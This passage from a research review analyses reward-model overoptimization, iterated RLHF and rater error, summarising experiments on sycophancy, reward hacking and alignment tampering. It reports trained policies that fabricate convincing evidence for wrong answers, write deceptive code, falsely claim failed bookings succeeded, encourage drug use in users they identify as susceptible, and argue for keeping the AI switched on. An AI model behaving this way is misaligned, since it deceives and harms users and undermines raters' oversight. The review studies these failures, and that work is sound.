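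Gauthier and colleagues then changed the reward model while keeping the policy's training the same. With 256 units per layer instead of 32, standard training largely avoided collapse. Enlarging the buffer from 1 sample to 500 did not reliably help, but when they kept the whole history, the small reward model also guided the policy close to the peak. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that myopic training inevitably causes collapse. They suggest that collapse requires both a reward model too small for its task and a short buffer, and that developers can fix either without giving the policy a new objective. Wolf and colleagues also found that overoptimization tended to decrease over successive rounds of ordinary iterated training, as the reward models came closer to the preferences they were fitted to.

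Gauthier and colleagues also used the simulation to check the simplified curvature. They computed the correction with and without the actual curvature, and the two results pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports the simplification as an approximation to the formula. It gives less support to the formula itself, because the derivation assumes that the reward model is at a minimum, and the negative curvature means that it was not.

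### Results with a language model

The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, as the policy. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base with only its final linear layer trainable. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens. Standard training picked the answer with the highest reward-model score and taught the policy to imitate it, while FPO picked the one with the highest corrected score. The reward model then trained on the oracle's preference between the chosen answer and a reference answer.

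Each finished policy answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers in pairs, with no labels to show which policy wrote each one.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's share, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle vs. standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs. standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
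| FPO with oracle vs. lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The oracle version's advantage over standard training is very unlikely to come from chance variation in the questions (p ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹²). For the lookahead version, p is 0.029 on a one-sided test but would be about 0.06 on a two-sided test. Gauthier and colleagues used only one random seed, so neither p-value reflects how much the outcome would vary if they repeated the training.

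Besides foresight, the oracle version has more information than standard training when it chooses a candidate. Its correction uses the oracle's preferences among all eight candidates, while standard training uses only the reward model's score. Some of the gain may come from that extra information. A useful control would pick the candidate the oracle prefers, ignoring how that choice steers the next reward model, but the paper reports no such run. The lookahead version is a fairer test of foresight because it chooses without oracle preferences, and its gain over standard training is much smaller.

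The lookahead estimate agreed with the oracle on whether an answer was overrated or underrated for 92.7% of the candidates in a training run. If knowing the direction of the error were enough, the lookahead version should have captured much of the oracle version's gain. It did not, so either the size of the error matters a great deal, or the oracle version won largely because it had better information.

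The oracle is also a strange substitute for human preference because it is a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model the policy started from. Its "utility" is the average log-probability it assigns to the answer's tokens, plus a constant and kept within fixed limits. An answer therefore rates highly if it is likely under the starting model, whether or not it is true. Favoring such answers keeps the policy close to the starting model, much as a KL penalty does. The policy trained with the oracle may have been more truthful simply because training damaged it less.

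The judge's verdicts could also reflect a preference for caution, because its instructions were to punish confident falsehoods and included no explicit penalty for declining to answer. In the examples that Gauthier and colleagues print, the oracle version often declines. When asked to complete the name of the Gulf federation that starts with "United", it replied that it had no information, while the other two policies correctly named the United Arab Emirates. These are selected examples, so they can't show how much of the 63.2% comes from refusals. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so general ability did not visibly suffer.

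Because the backbone is frozen, only a linear layer of the reward model is trained. This makes the comparison loss convex, and a penalty on large weights makes it strongly convex, so the experiment is closer to the theory than it would be with a full neural reward model. Freezing the backbone also makes the experiment less like deployed systems, in which retraining can change the features that the reward model extracts. The policy and the reward model each took a step after every four prompts, about 125 steps in all. This timing fits the theory less well, because nothing ensured that the reward model came close to convergence between policy updates.

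Questions about sycophancy and deceptive premises are the most relevant to rater-directed behavior, but only 59 of the 817 questions were of these kinds. The oracle version beat standard training on 43 of them and lost on 13. The lookahead version won 21 and lost 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The earlier version of the paper, which used Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, reported smaller effects. The oracle version won 56.6% of the decided comparisons, and the cruder penalty won 50.9%, which was not significantly different from standard training.

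### Foresight with accurate raters

Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that when the reward model is imperfect, a higher value of F does not necessarily mean better answers. They expect a far-sighted policy to stay where the reward model is reliable, but they argue this part of their case informally and do not prove it.

The steering term can favor bad answers even if every label is accurate. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and an answer's confidence, from 0 to 1, is added to its quality on easy questions and subtracted on hard ones. The reward model has only one weight for confidence. If the policy is fully confident on easy questions and has confidence *z* on hard ones, refitting by squared error gives a weight of (1 − z²)/(1 + z²). The average score is that weight times (1 + z)/2, which peaks at a *z* of about 0.21, although quality is highest when *z* is 0.

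The best value for *z* is zero. A far-sighted policy still bluffs a little on hard questions, because its good answers to easy ones maintain the credit for confidence. A myopic policy does much worse, because it keeps raising *z* as long as the weight on confidence is positive. It ends with full confidence everywhere and an average quality of zero. FPO's simplified correction counts only an answer's effect on its own score, so it omits the incentive to use some answers to raise the scores of others. In this respect it may be safer than the exact formula.

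### Foresight when raters are wrong

The derivation never uses the fact that the labels are true. U enters only as the value that the reward model learns to predict, and in feedback training that value is the raters' approval, *h*. Replacing U with *h* and writing *s* for κ‖∇r‖² turns the correction into

corrected score = r − s(r − h)

Accurate labels would have given r − s(r − q), where *q* is true quality. The actual reward minus this value is s(h − q), so every answer that raters overrate gets a bonus proportional to how much they overrate it.

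Suppose a plain answer has a quality, an approval and a score of 1. A flattering answer has a quality of 0.5 and an approval of 1.5, but the reward model has so far learned only part of the raters' taste and gives it 0.8. With s = 1:

| | Current score | Corrected with accurate labels | Corrected with raters' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

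A myopic policy would give the plain answer until further refits of the reward model raised the score for flattery. The corrected policy anticipates those refits and flatters immediately. In this case, foresight removes the delay before the policy does what raters approve of, and that delay was the only reason the policy would have given the better answer.

The effect is less harmful when raters tolerate a fault only up to a point. If raters in the length example add an unearned point for every hundred words, their approval is 3a − a². A far-sighted policy stops at 150 words, where approval peaks and true quality has fallen from 1 to 0.75. A myopic policy continues to 300 words, where even these raters' approval is zero and true quality is −3. Foresight improves the result by keeping the policy from exceeding the length raters prefer, but the policy still settles on the answer they like best.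 The proxy gap consists of reward model error and rater error, and foresight can reduce only the first.

The lookahead version behaves the same way, because the raters' labels cause the change between checkpoints. If an update increases the lead of flattering answers, the estimate raises their score further, as if they had been underrated. The estimate's 92.7% agreement with the oracle doesn't count against this, because the same oracle supplied the labels.

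This also limits what the theory can explain about sycophancy, which Gauthier and colleagues describe as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overestimating it. With accurate labels, their correction lowers the score of any flattery that the reward model overrates. Steering favors flattery if the raters approve of it, or if the reward model can't distinguish it from a cue that deserves reward, such as politeness. In the first case, the reward model need not overestimate anything relative to its labels.

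Raters can also approve of the wrong answers because they judge too early. *RLHS* argues that shortsighted feedback alone can produce sycophancy and deception. It proposes simulating the plausible consequences of an answer before asking for feedback. This significantly reduced misaligned behavior under both PPO and direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the notation above, the delay brings *h* closer to *q*, which gives a policy that anticipates its raters a better target.

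## Experiments with simulated raters and repeated retraining

In theory, a feedback loop can cycle, settle or collapse, depending on how the labels change with the policy and how much the reward model retains from earlier rounds. Most experiments use a gold reward model as the rater, so they test how well retraining corrects reward model error, but not what happens to flattery that human raters enjoy.

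### The curve for a single round

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies of 1.2 billion parameters against reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, with a 6-billion-parameter gold model supplying the labels. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

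R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The score peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. It returns to its starting level at *e* times that distance, where the divergence is about 7.4 times as large. α hardly changed with reward model size, but β was smaller for larger models, so their scores peaked higher and at a greater distance.

The curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality, so overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model.

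Gao and colleagues also worked out on paper what several rounds should do. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If *k* rounds together cover a distance *d*, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Splitting the same distance into two rounds therefore adds 0.69βd. A third round adds another 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd, so each extra round adds less.

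Developers might instead add rounds of a fixed length *s*. On these assumptions, every round contributes the same amount, and the total over k rounds is k·s(α − β ln s). Adding rounds therefore increases the total if each round ends before the curve returns to zero, and reduces it if each ends later. Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment.

### Four rounds with a fixed rater

Wolf and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on repeated retraining, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the simulated rater. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, first fine-tuned on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing feedback methods. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. In each of four rounds, the gold model labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. They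 used eight random seeds in nearly every setting and tested the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

The experiment used a KL penalty of β = 0.0001, 400 times smaller than the one Singhal and colleagues used. A penalty this small hardly restrains the policy, so the length of the round limits how far it moves. In the flattery game, a steady pull toward a reference policy made play settle, and this experiment almost entirely lacks that pull.

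In each round of the main setup, the reward model trained on all labels so far and the policy restarted from the supervised model. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the gold scores rose. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every setup.

Averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which training moves the policy toward. Wolf and colleagues therefore rescaled both models' scores and compared the whole distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions match. In every round the discrepancy rose again once the policy had moved far enough, and it rose fastest in the first round. So retraining kept the reward model reliable for more of each round, but every round still continued after the reward model had become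 unreliable.

### Pooled labels and latest labels

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of training the reward model, restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. They used all labels pooled, only the newest 1,000, or a constant-size sample from all rounds. Pooling gave the highest gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy fell to negative gold scores, while the fourth-round policies stayed positive with all three methods.

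Pooling resembles fictitious play, and using only the newest labels resembles a best response to the last move. This is only an analogy, because the policy in these runs trained against the newest reward model alone. Still, the three treatments allow some explanations to be separated:

| Comparison | What differs | Labels | Effect on gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest labels, round 4 vs. round 1 | Which policy wrote the responses | 1,000 in both | No collapse at high divergence |
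| Constant-size sample vs. latest labels | Older responses in the mix | 1,000 in both | Slight gain |
| Pooled vs. constant-size sample | Number of labels | 4,000 vs. 1,000 | Clear gain at 50–200 nats |

The number of labels is the same in the top row, so the improvement there comes from labels on responses that an earlier policy reached by exploiting an earlier reward model. Iteration is meant to provide this correction, though the latest-labels setting is the one with only four seeds. The middle row comes closest to testing memory alone, which had little effect. Most of pooling's advantage appears in the last row, where the number of labels changes, and Wolf and colleagues also attribute the advantage to that change.

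Earlier measurements support them. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Making four passes over the same labels didn't improve the reward models, but using four times as many labels helped substantially. Wolf and colleagues' models started from other checkpoints, so their threshold may differ. If it is similar, their first reward model was below it and their last pooled one was well above it.

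Diminishing returns from more data would also explain part of the flattening. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that developers allow. In their tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law fitted closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%. If log M is the limiting term, going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 raises the best attainable gain by about 5%, the next 1,000 by about 3% and the 1,000 after that by about 2%.

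These percentages describe the best point on the curve, so they don't measure how much pooling helps a policy that has already trained too long. Aouad and colleagues also drew all their responses from one fixed policy, so their law doesn't cover the benefit of fresh responses. It does suggest that accumulating labels allows only limited extra training, because the divergence they recommend grows with log M, and quadrupling the labels raises it by only about 1.4 nats.

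### Averaging old reward models

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the old reward models with the new one by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging the networks' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods did much better than using the newest model alone. Averaging several models' scores had also helped little in the single-round experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), from which they took much of their setup.

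With 160 million parameters, the average score and the lowest score both improved a good deal and approached the results of pooled labels by the fourth round. In theory, using the lowest score would remove the cycle in the flattery game, because an exploit stays penalized if any past reward model penalizes it. But this rule only works if each old model is right about the responses it penalizes, which may be why it needed larger models.

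### Restarting the policy or continuing it

Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, performance got worse. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With restarts and the same sampling of labels, scores improved every round. The results for the continued policy contradict Wolf and colleagues' remark that the final round beat the earlier ones for every method.

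The failure has been attributed partly to a loss of variety. After long training the policy gives nearly the same response each time, which leaves PPO few alternatives to reinforce. This similarity probably also makes the labels less informative, because the rater is comparing two almost identical answers.

Blending the previous policy's weights with those it had started from worked better, and scores rose steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover. Blending improved with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that with more rounds it might match or overtake restarting.

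A simple explanation, based on the formula for rounds of fixed length, is that 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty took the policy past its peak, and continuing from there lowered its quality further. A continued policy might do well if each round stopped earlier. Ackermann and colleagues did continue their policy from stage to stage, with a penalty 500 times heavier, and its quality kept rising.

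Restarting also tests whether a reward model works for a policy other than the one it was trained with. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites work by McKinney and colleagues in which reward functions learned online failed to train new policies from scratch. The paper's own repaired reward functions did work for new policies. In a simulation of glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the repair had used, while in a simulated pandemic longer training helped. A reward model that has worked over several rounds may therefore be reliable only for rounds of about the same length.

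### Cycling, damping or more data

With restarts, the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed even when the reward model was trained on only the newest labels. This counts against the strongest version of the cycle, in which the reward model merely swaps one penalty for another and the gap stays as wide as before. The gap probably narrowed because real exploits overlap. A network that learns to penalize one kind of empty text may also penalize others, and so cover more exploits than the evaluator in the toy game.

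Damping is harder to distinguish from the effect of more data. A damped loop can overshoot, with rounds alternating between too harsh and too lenient. The averages for restarted policies do not show this alternation, but they combine all the seeds, and if different seeds swing at different times, the swings cancel. Gold scores also cannot be used to identify the exploit. A policy that switched from padding to false precision would keep the same score if both reduced quality equally.

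Four rounds are also very few. They would reveal a policy that switches exploits every round, but in the fictitious-play example the policy switches only once in its first four rounds, and its later phases grow longer. Scoring the first policy's responses with every later reward model would take little compute and could show whether the loop forgets. If the second reward model lowered their scores and the fourth raised them again, the loop would be forgetting, and an old exploit could return.

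The simulated rater in these experiments is a fixed gold model that always gives the same verdict on the same pair, so the labels change only because the responses do. Human raters may tire of padding and then become more tolerant once it is rare, which alone could make padding return in cycles. The experiments leave out this cause, one of the likelier ones, so their good results for retraining are an upper estimate of what to expect with human raters.

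### Reweighting the old labels

New labels may not be necessary to adapt the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues refit it on the original comparisons but give more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. The weight on a comparison of responses A and B to a prompt *x* is

w = [π(A|x) · π(B|x)] / [π₁(A|x) · π₁(B|x)]

where π is the current policy and π₁ the one that wrote the responses. If both responses have become twice as probable, the comparison counts four times as much. With unlimited comparisons, the weighted fit matches the best reward model for the current policy's responses, even if the network is too simple to match the rater everywhere. In the toy problem where ordinary training had stalled, three rounds of this brought the policy close to the optimum.

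They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the rater. Over three seeds, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Two stages of the new method reached 71.4% and three stages 73.6%. With GPT-4.1 nano as the rater and judge, the figures were 57.0%, 62.9% and 70.4%.

The weights may account for little of this gain. The raw ratios become extreme for long texts, so Ackermann and colleagues used a modified ratio that can't exceed ten and raised it to the power 0.001. A comparison whose probability has fallen by a factor of a billion then counts only about 2% less than one whose probability hasn't changed.

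A set of single-seed runs points the same way:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| First reward model throughout, KL reference moved to the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The language-model results from Ackermann and colleagues are better evidence for moving the KL reference than for importance weighting. Moving the reference accounts for most of the improvement. The remaining one to four points are about as large as the variation between seeds, and heavier weighting brought no consistent benefit. The paper doesn't report a run that refits the reward model without weights, which would have shown whether the weights themselves help.

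They also ran one seed for five stages. The win rate rose from 59.7% for PPO to 68.6%, 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9% with two, three, four and five stages. The gains flattened much as they did for Wolf and colleagues, whose loop used no new labels, so a plateau by itself is weak evidence of whether fresh feedback has finished correcting the reward model.

Ackermann and colleagues got better results when they retrained the reward model less often, which seems to conflict with the theory of learning speeds. They suspect the cause is the value network, which PPO uses to predict the expected score. They reset this network each time they retrained the reward model, and it is inaccurate for about the first 20,000 samples after a reset. Frequent retraining may therefore have done worse because of the resets rather than because the reward model changed too fast.

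*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model without labels on the new responses, continually during PPO. It reports faster training and higher true reward than with a fixed reward model. In both methods the old labels must already contain the relevant judgment, because reweighting cannot show that raters dislike an exploit if no labeled response contains it.

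### Evaluators that change during training

Several recent systems update the evaluator while training the policy. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) retrains the reward model on comparisons between the updated policy's answers and its predecessor's, but it runs for only two rounds. *CoRe* (2026) applies the idea to video. When the generator was trained against a fixed reward model, its score rose while image quality declined, so the method keeps refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples. *CoRe* attributes the decline to a lack of supervision on the outputs that training creates, which matches the top row of the comparison above.

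*EvoRS* (2026) comes closer to tracking exploits directly. In writing tasks, reward-hacking patterns became more common under a fixed reward and under a baseline that keeps changing its rubrics (lists of grading criteria). The patterns stayed rarer when the system revised the reward in response to failures in the policy's own outputs, and they declined further after a revision. The component that made the revisions had no access to the audit's categories, so it wasn't simply removing whatever the audit counted. On CoSER, a role-playing benchmark, the starting model scored 64.5, compared with 62.0 after training with a rubric-based baseline and 66.4 after training with the evolving reward. The failure of the changing rubrics suggests that an evaluator has to change in response to the exploits the policy has found.

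*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties as new exploit patterns appear. In the flattery game's terms, this evaluator can penalize a second exploit while still penalizing the first. The experiments include conversations in which a simulated patient answers the policy and the policy replies up to four times. Without the penalties, the policy found the same exploits as it had with single replies, even though its reward now depended on the whole exchange. The penalties remained effective in these conversations. They cover only patterns that have already been detected, so a feature that the reward model scores highly and the pattern detector does not flag would go unpenalized.

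## Experiments in which the labels themselves mislead

When a gold reward model is the rater, the labels used for retraining are always accurate. Human labels can mislead even when raters choose the better answer, because a reward model may learn to reward the wrong feature of that answer. Raters can also choose the worse answer. Researchers have tested both cases, though only a few experiments go beyond one round.

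### A bias bundled with quality

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a policy whose better answers also have an irrelevant habit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you". One kind is accurate and safe but mentions "AI" in almost every sentence. The other never mentions AI and tells the user to do something harmful without warning. On new prompts containing the phrase, 42.4% of the policy's answers had the AI habit, compared with 11.8% on other prompts.

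The policy then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. In 41.2% of the pairs only the chosen answer was biased toward "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one was. Twenty people recruited online also picked the best and worst answers for about 1,000 prompts, and in their pairs the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

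When two answers had nearly the same content, the rater, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model fitted to GPT-4.1's rankings scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. The labels record only which answer won, not why, so the reward model credited the keyword with some of the answers' quality. The error is in the reward model, since the rater judged the answers well.

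Training then amplified the bias. PPO raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 0.19 to 1.00, and direct preference optimization also raised it to 1.00. Under best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the share rose from 0.20 to 0.60. Hahm and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling also amplified nine other biases, including praise for Nike, populist propaganda and arguments for keeping the AI switched on. They call the process *alignment tampering*, although it requires no intent on the model's part.

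Harmful advice is an unusually weak competitor, so another experiment used a policy whose biased answers were only slightly better than its other answers. The bias rate still rose from 11.0% to 33.2% under best-of-16, but it did not rise when the two kinds of answer were about equally good.

Hahm and colleagues mixed such pairs into an ordinary human preference dataset. Even when the pairs made up only 5% of the data, the reward model amplified the bias about as much as one fitted to the original tampered dataset. So a developer who reuses labels on another model's outputs could import a bias without noticing. The effect was weaker when the policy did not already have a strong bias. In two ordinary models trained with PPO against reward models fitted to the tampered data, the bias rose from 10.0% to 21.4% and from 11.0% to 15.0%, far short of 100%.

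### When the reward model is right about the keyword

Much of the amplification comes from the policy. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with four public reward models that had not been trained on the tampered data. The bias rate still rose, even though these models scored the answer with "AI" higher in only 13% to 30% of pairs with matched content.

A result from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explains why. They show that the direction in which training moves a behavior depends on the covariance between that behavior and the reward under the starting policy. For a behavior that is either present or absent, this reduces to a difference between two averages. If a share *p* of the answers to a prompt have the feature, a small amount of training changes that share by about

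p(1 − p) × (average score with the feature − average score without it) / β

With p = 0.2, a gap of 0.5 and β = 1, the share rises to about 28%. The formula compares all answers that have the feature with all that lack it, so any other differences between the two groups also affect the result. Skywork-Reward, one of the public reward models, gave the policy's biased answers an average score of −6.3 and its unbiased answers −37.4. It gave lower scores to answers with the keyword when all else was equal, but this policy's biased and unbiased answers also differed greatly in other ways.

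So a reward model can score both the keyword and the answers correctly and still make the keyword more common, because the policy rarely produces a good answer without it. PPO might eventually find such answers, since it can reinforce rare ones. Hahm and colleagues tested the public reward models only with best-of-N sampling, which is limited to answers the policy already produces.

### Five rounds of retraining

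Hahm and colleagues also tested whether iterated RLHF removes the bias. After each round, they had the best-performing policy answer 2,560 new prompts and asked GPT-4.1 to rank the answers. They added the new pairs to the old ones, trained a new reward model on all of them, and ran PPO again from the original biased policy.

The bias rose about as fast in rounds two and three as in round one. It rose more slowly in round four, and retraining largely suppressed it in round five. But answer quality, measured by how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's, also improved more slowly in round five.

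The makeup of the label pool changed as follows:

| Round | Pairs in pool | Only chosen answer biased | Both biased | Only rejected answer biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 41.2% | 3.1% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 7,680 | 28.5% | 34.4% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 10,240 | 22.5% | 49.7% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 18.3% | 59.4% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 15,360 | 16.9% | 64.5% | 0.04% |

Once a policy mentions AI in every answer, both answers in each new pair mention it. Any credit for the keyword then cancels out, so the bias no longer predicts the choice. Hahm and colleagues attribute the improvement to the growing share of these pairs.

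But the new labels contain almost no evidence against the keyword, so retraining only diluted the misleading pairs. Multiplying the percentages by the pool sizes shows that only the rejected answer was biased in about six pairs throughout, while the number of pairs in which only the chosen answer was biased grew from about 2,110 to about 2,590.

Quality rose slowly in round five, so the last reward model had probably just become worse at distinguishing the policy's good answers from its harmful ones. Dilution could instead have taught it something useful, because pairs in which both answers mention AI show what raters value apart from the keyword. A reward model that learned this could fit the old pairs using quality alone. It would then score the policy's good answers much higher than its harmful ones, and quality would rise quickly.

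Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the policy was the most reliable choice, but they started from an ordinary policy. Here, each restart brings back the starting policy's combination of quality and bias, whatever the previous round achieved. Continuing from the previous policy might be no better, because if that policy mentions AI in every answer, PPO has no other answers to reinforce.

A sixth round might have brought the bias back, though five rounds are too few to tell. When a policy mentions AI less often, more of its answer pairs contain only one biased answer, and that answer nearly always wins. Suppressing the bias may therefore recreate the kind of data the policy learned it from. This may have begun in the last batch of labels, collected after round four had slowed the bias. About 250 of its 2,560 pairs had a biased winner and an unbiased loser, compared with between 40 and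 110 in each earlier batch.

The same rater could have corrected the reward model if it had compared answers with equal content, because it then preferred the one without the keyword. The loop rarely produced such pairs. A developer would have to create them, for example by rewriting an answer without the suspect feature and asking raters to compare the two versions, and would need to know which feature to suspect.

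Reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features did not solve the problem either. With InfoRM and RRM, the bias rate under PPO peaked at 0.59 and 0.67, but the policies won only 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting policy. With WARM, the policy won more than 90% of comparisons, but the bias rate reached 1.00.

Hahm and colleagues engineered the bias, and they say it is still an open question whether alignment tampering arises naturally in standard training. Their test with slightly better answers shows that tampering doesn't require a strong link between bias and quality, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training creates such links.

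### Evaluators who approve of wrong answers

Raters also make mistakes that no choice of pairs would fix. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found people more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views in existing human preference data. Shapira and colleagues describe when such a bias gives agreement a higher average reward, so that training amplifies agreement. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from increasing. The penalty is meant to override the raters' preferences, so a developer would have to reapply it after every refit.

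The best-known human study of this problem is Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one and could run their own tests. For each task, evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 problems, without knowing which were which. They earned more for correct verdicts.

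For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on human judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Evaluator error, before → after |
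|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The outputs barely became more correct. Lower effort does not explain why evaluators approved more of them, since evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence for its answers, and its programs were harder to read. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness as a control, the outputs became more correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

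The question-answering result now looks much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found that the code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens before giving them to the policy. In about 86% to 88% of examples, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward models received no passage at all. Because the policy usually could not determine the answer and the reward models could not check it, persuasive argument was the main way to raise the score. In the replication, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

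Chandna and colleagues then gave both sides the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a final accuracy near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but some other change also helped stop the exploitation.

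They repaired only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown how often people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was an intentional part of a realistic evaluation. The criticism applies less to the programming result. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and the reward was a fixed rule that ran the programs.

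Neither study ran a second round of training with the same evaluators, but their results suggest that it would probably remove the errors evaluators can catch in ten minutes and leave the ones they can't, because evaluators would repeat those mistakes in each new round. A reward model without access to the passage could learn which styles of argument evaluators reject, but not which answers are right. With access, it would learn the evaluators' verdicts, which were wrong 58.5% of the time after task-specific training. For the programs, evaluators would reject about half of the wrong outputs and approve the rest.

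*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found that RLHF increased both approval and misleading language in other tasks. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. Retraining a reward model on such ratings would do little to make it penalize any of these.

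*RLHS* gave raters simulated hindsight before they judged. In three simulated consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this left users better off than immediate feedback did, and their satisfaction stayed high. The improvement came from giving raters more information, which another round of immediate ratings would not do.

### Policies that learn whom to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels on the current policy's conversations in each iteration and trained on them directly, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. They used no separate reward model, so there was no learned model of the raters' judgments to go out of date. Other language models played the users.

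The starting policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which at first behaved well almost all the time because of its safety training. In one setting, users described harmful urges and gave good ratings for encouragement. In another, the policy tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users who couldn't see the failure disliked hearing about it. Other settings covered advice on risky choices and political questions. Within a few iterations, the policy was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. These behaviors became more extreme as training continued, until the reward leveled off. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behavior.

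Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to directly testing whether fresh labels from the same raters correct rater error. The fresh labels made the behavior worse, and it settled at a high level instead of cycling. However, the simulated users never learned from experience. A real traveler who arrived at the airport without a ticket might rate the next confirmation differently.

Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users in the therapy-like setting who rewarded harmful encouragement to as little as 2%. The policy learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while treating the other users appropriately.

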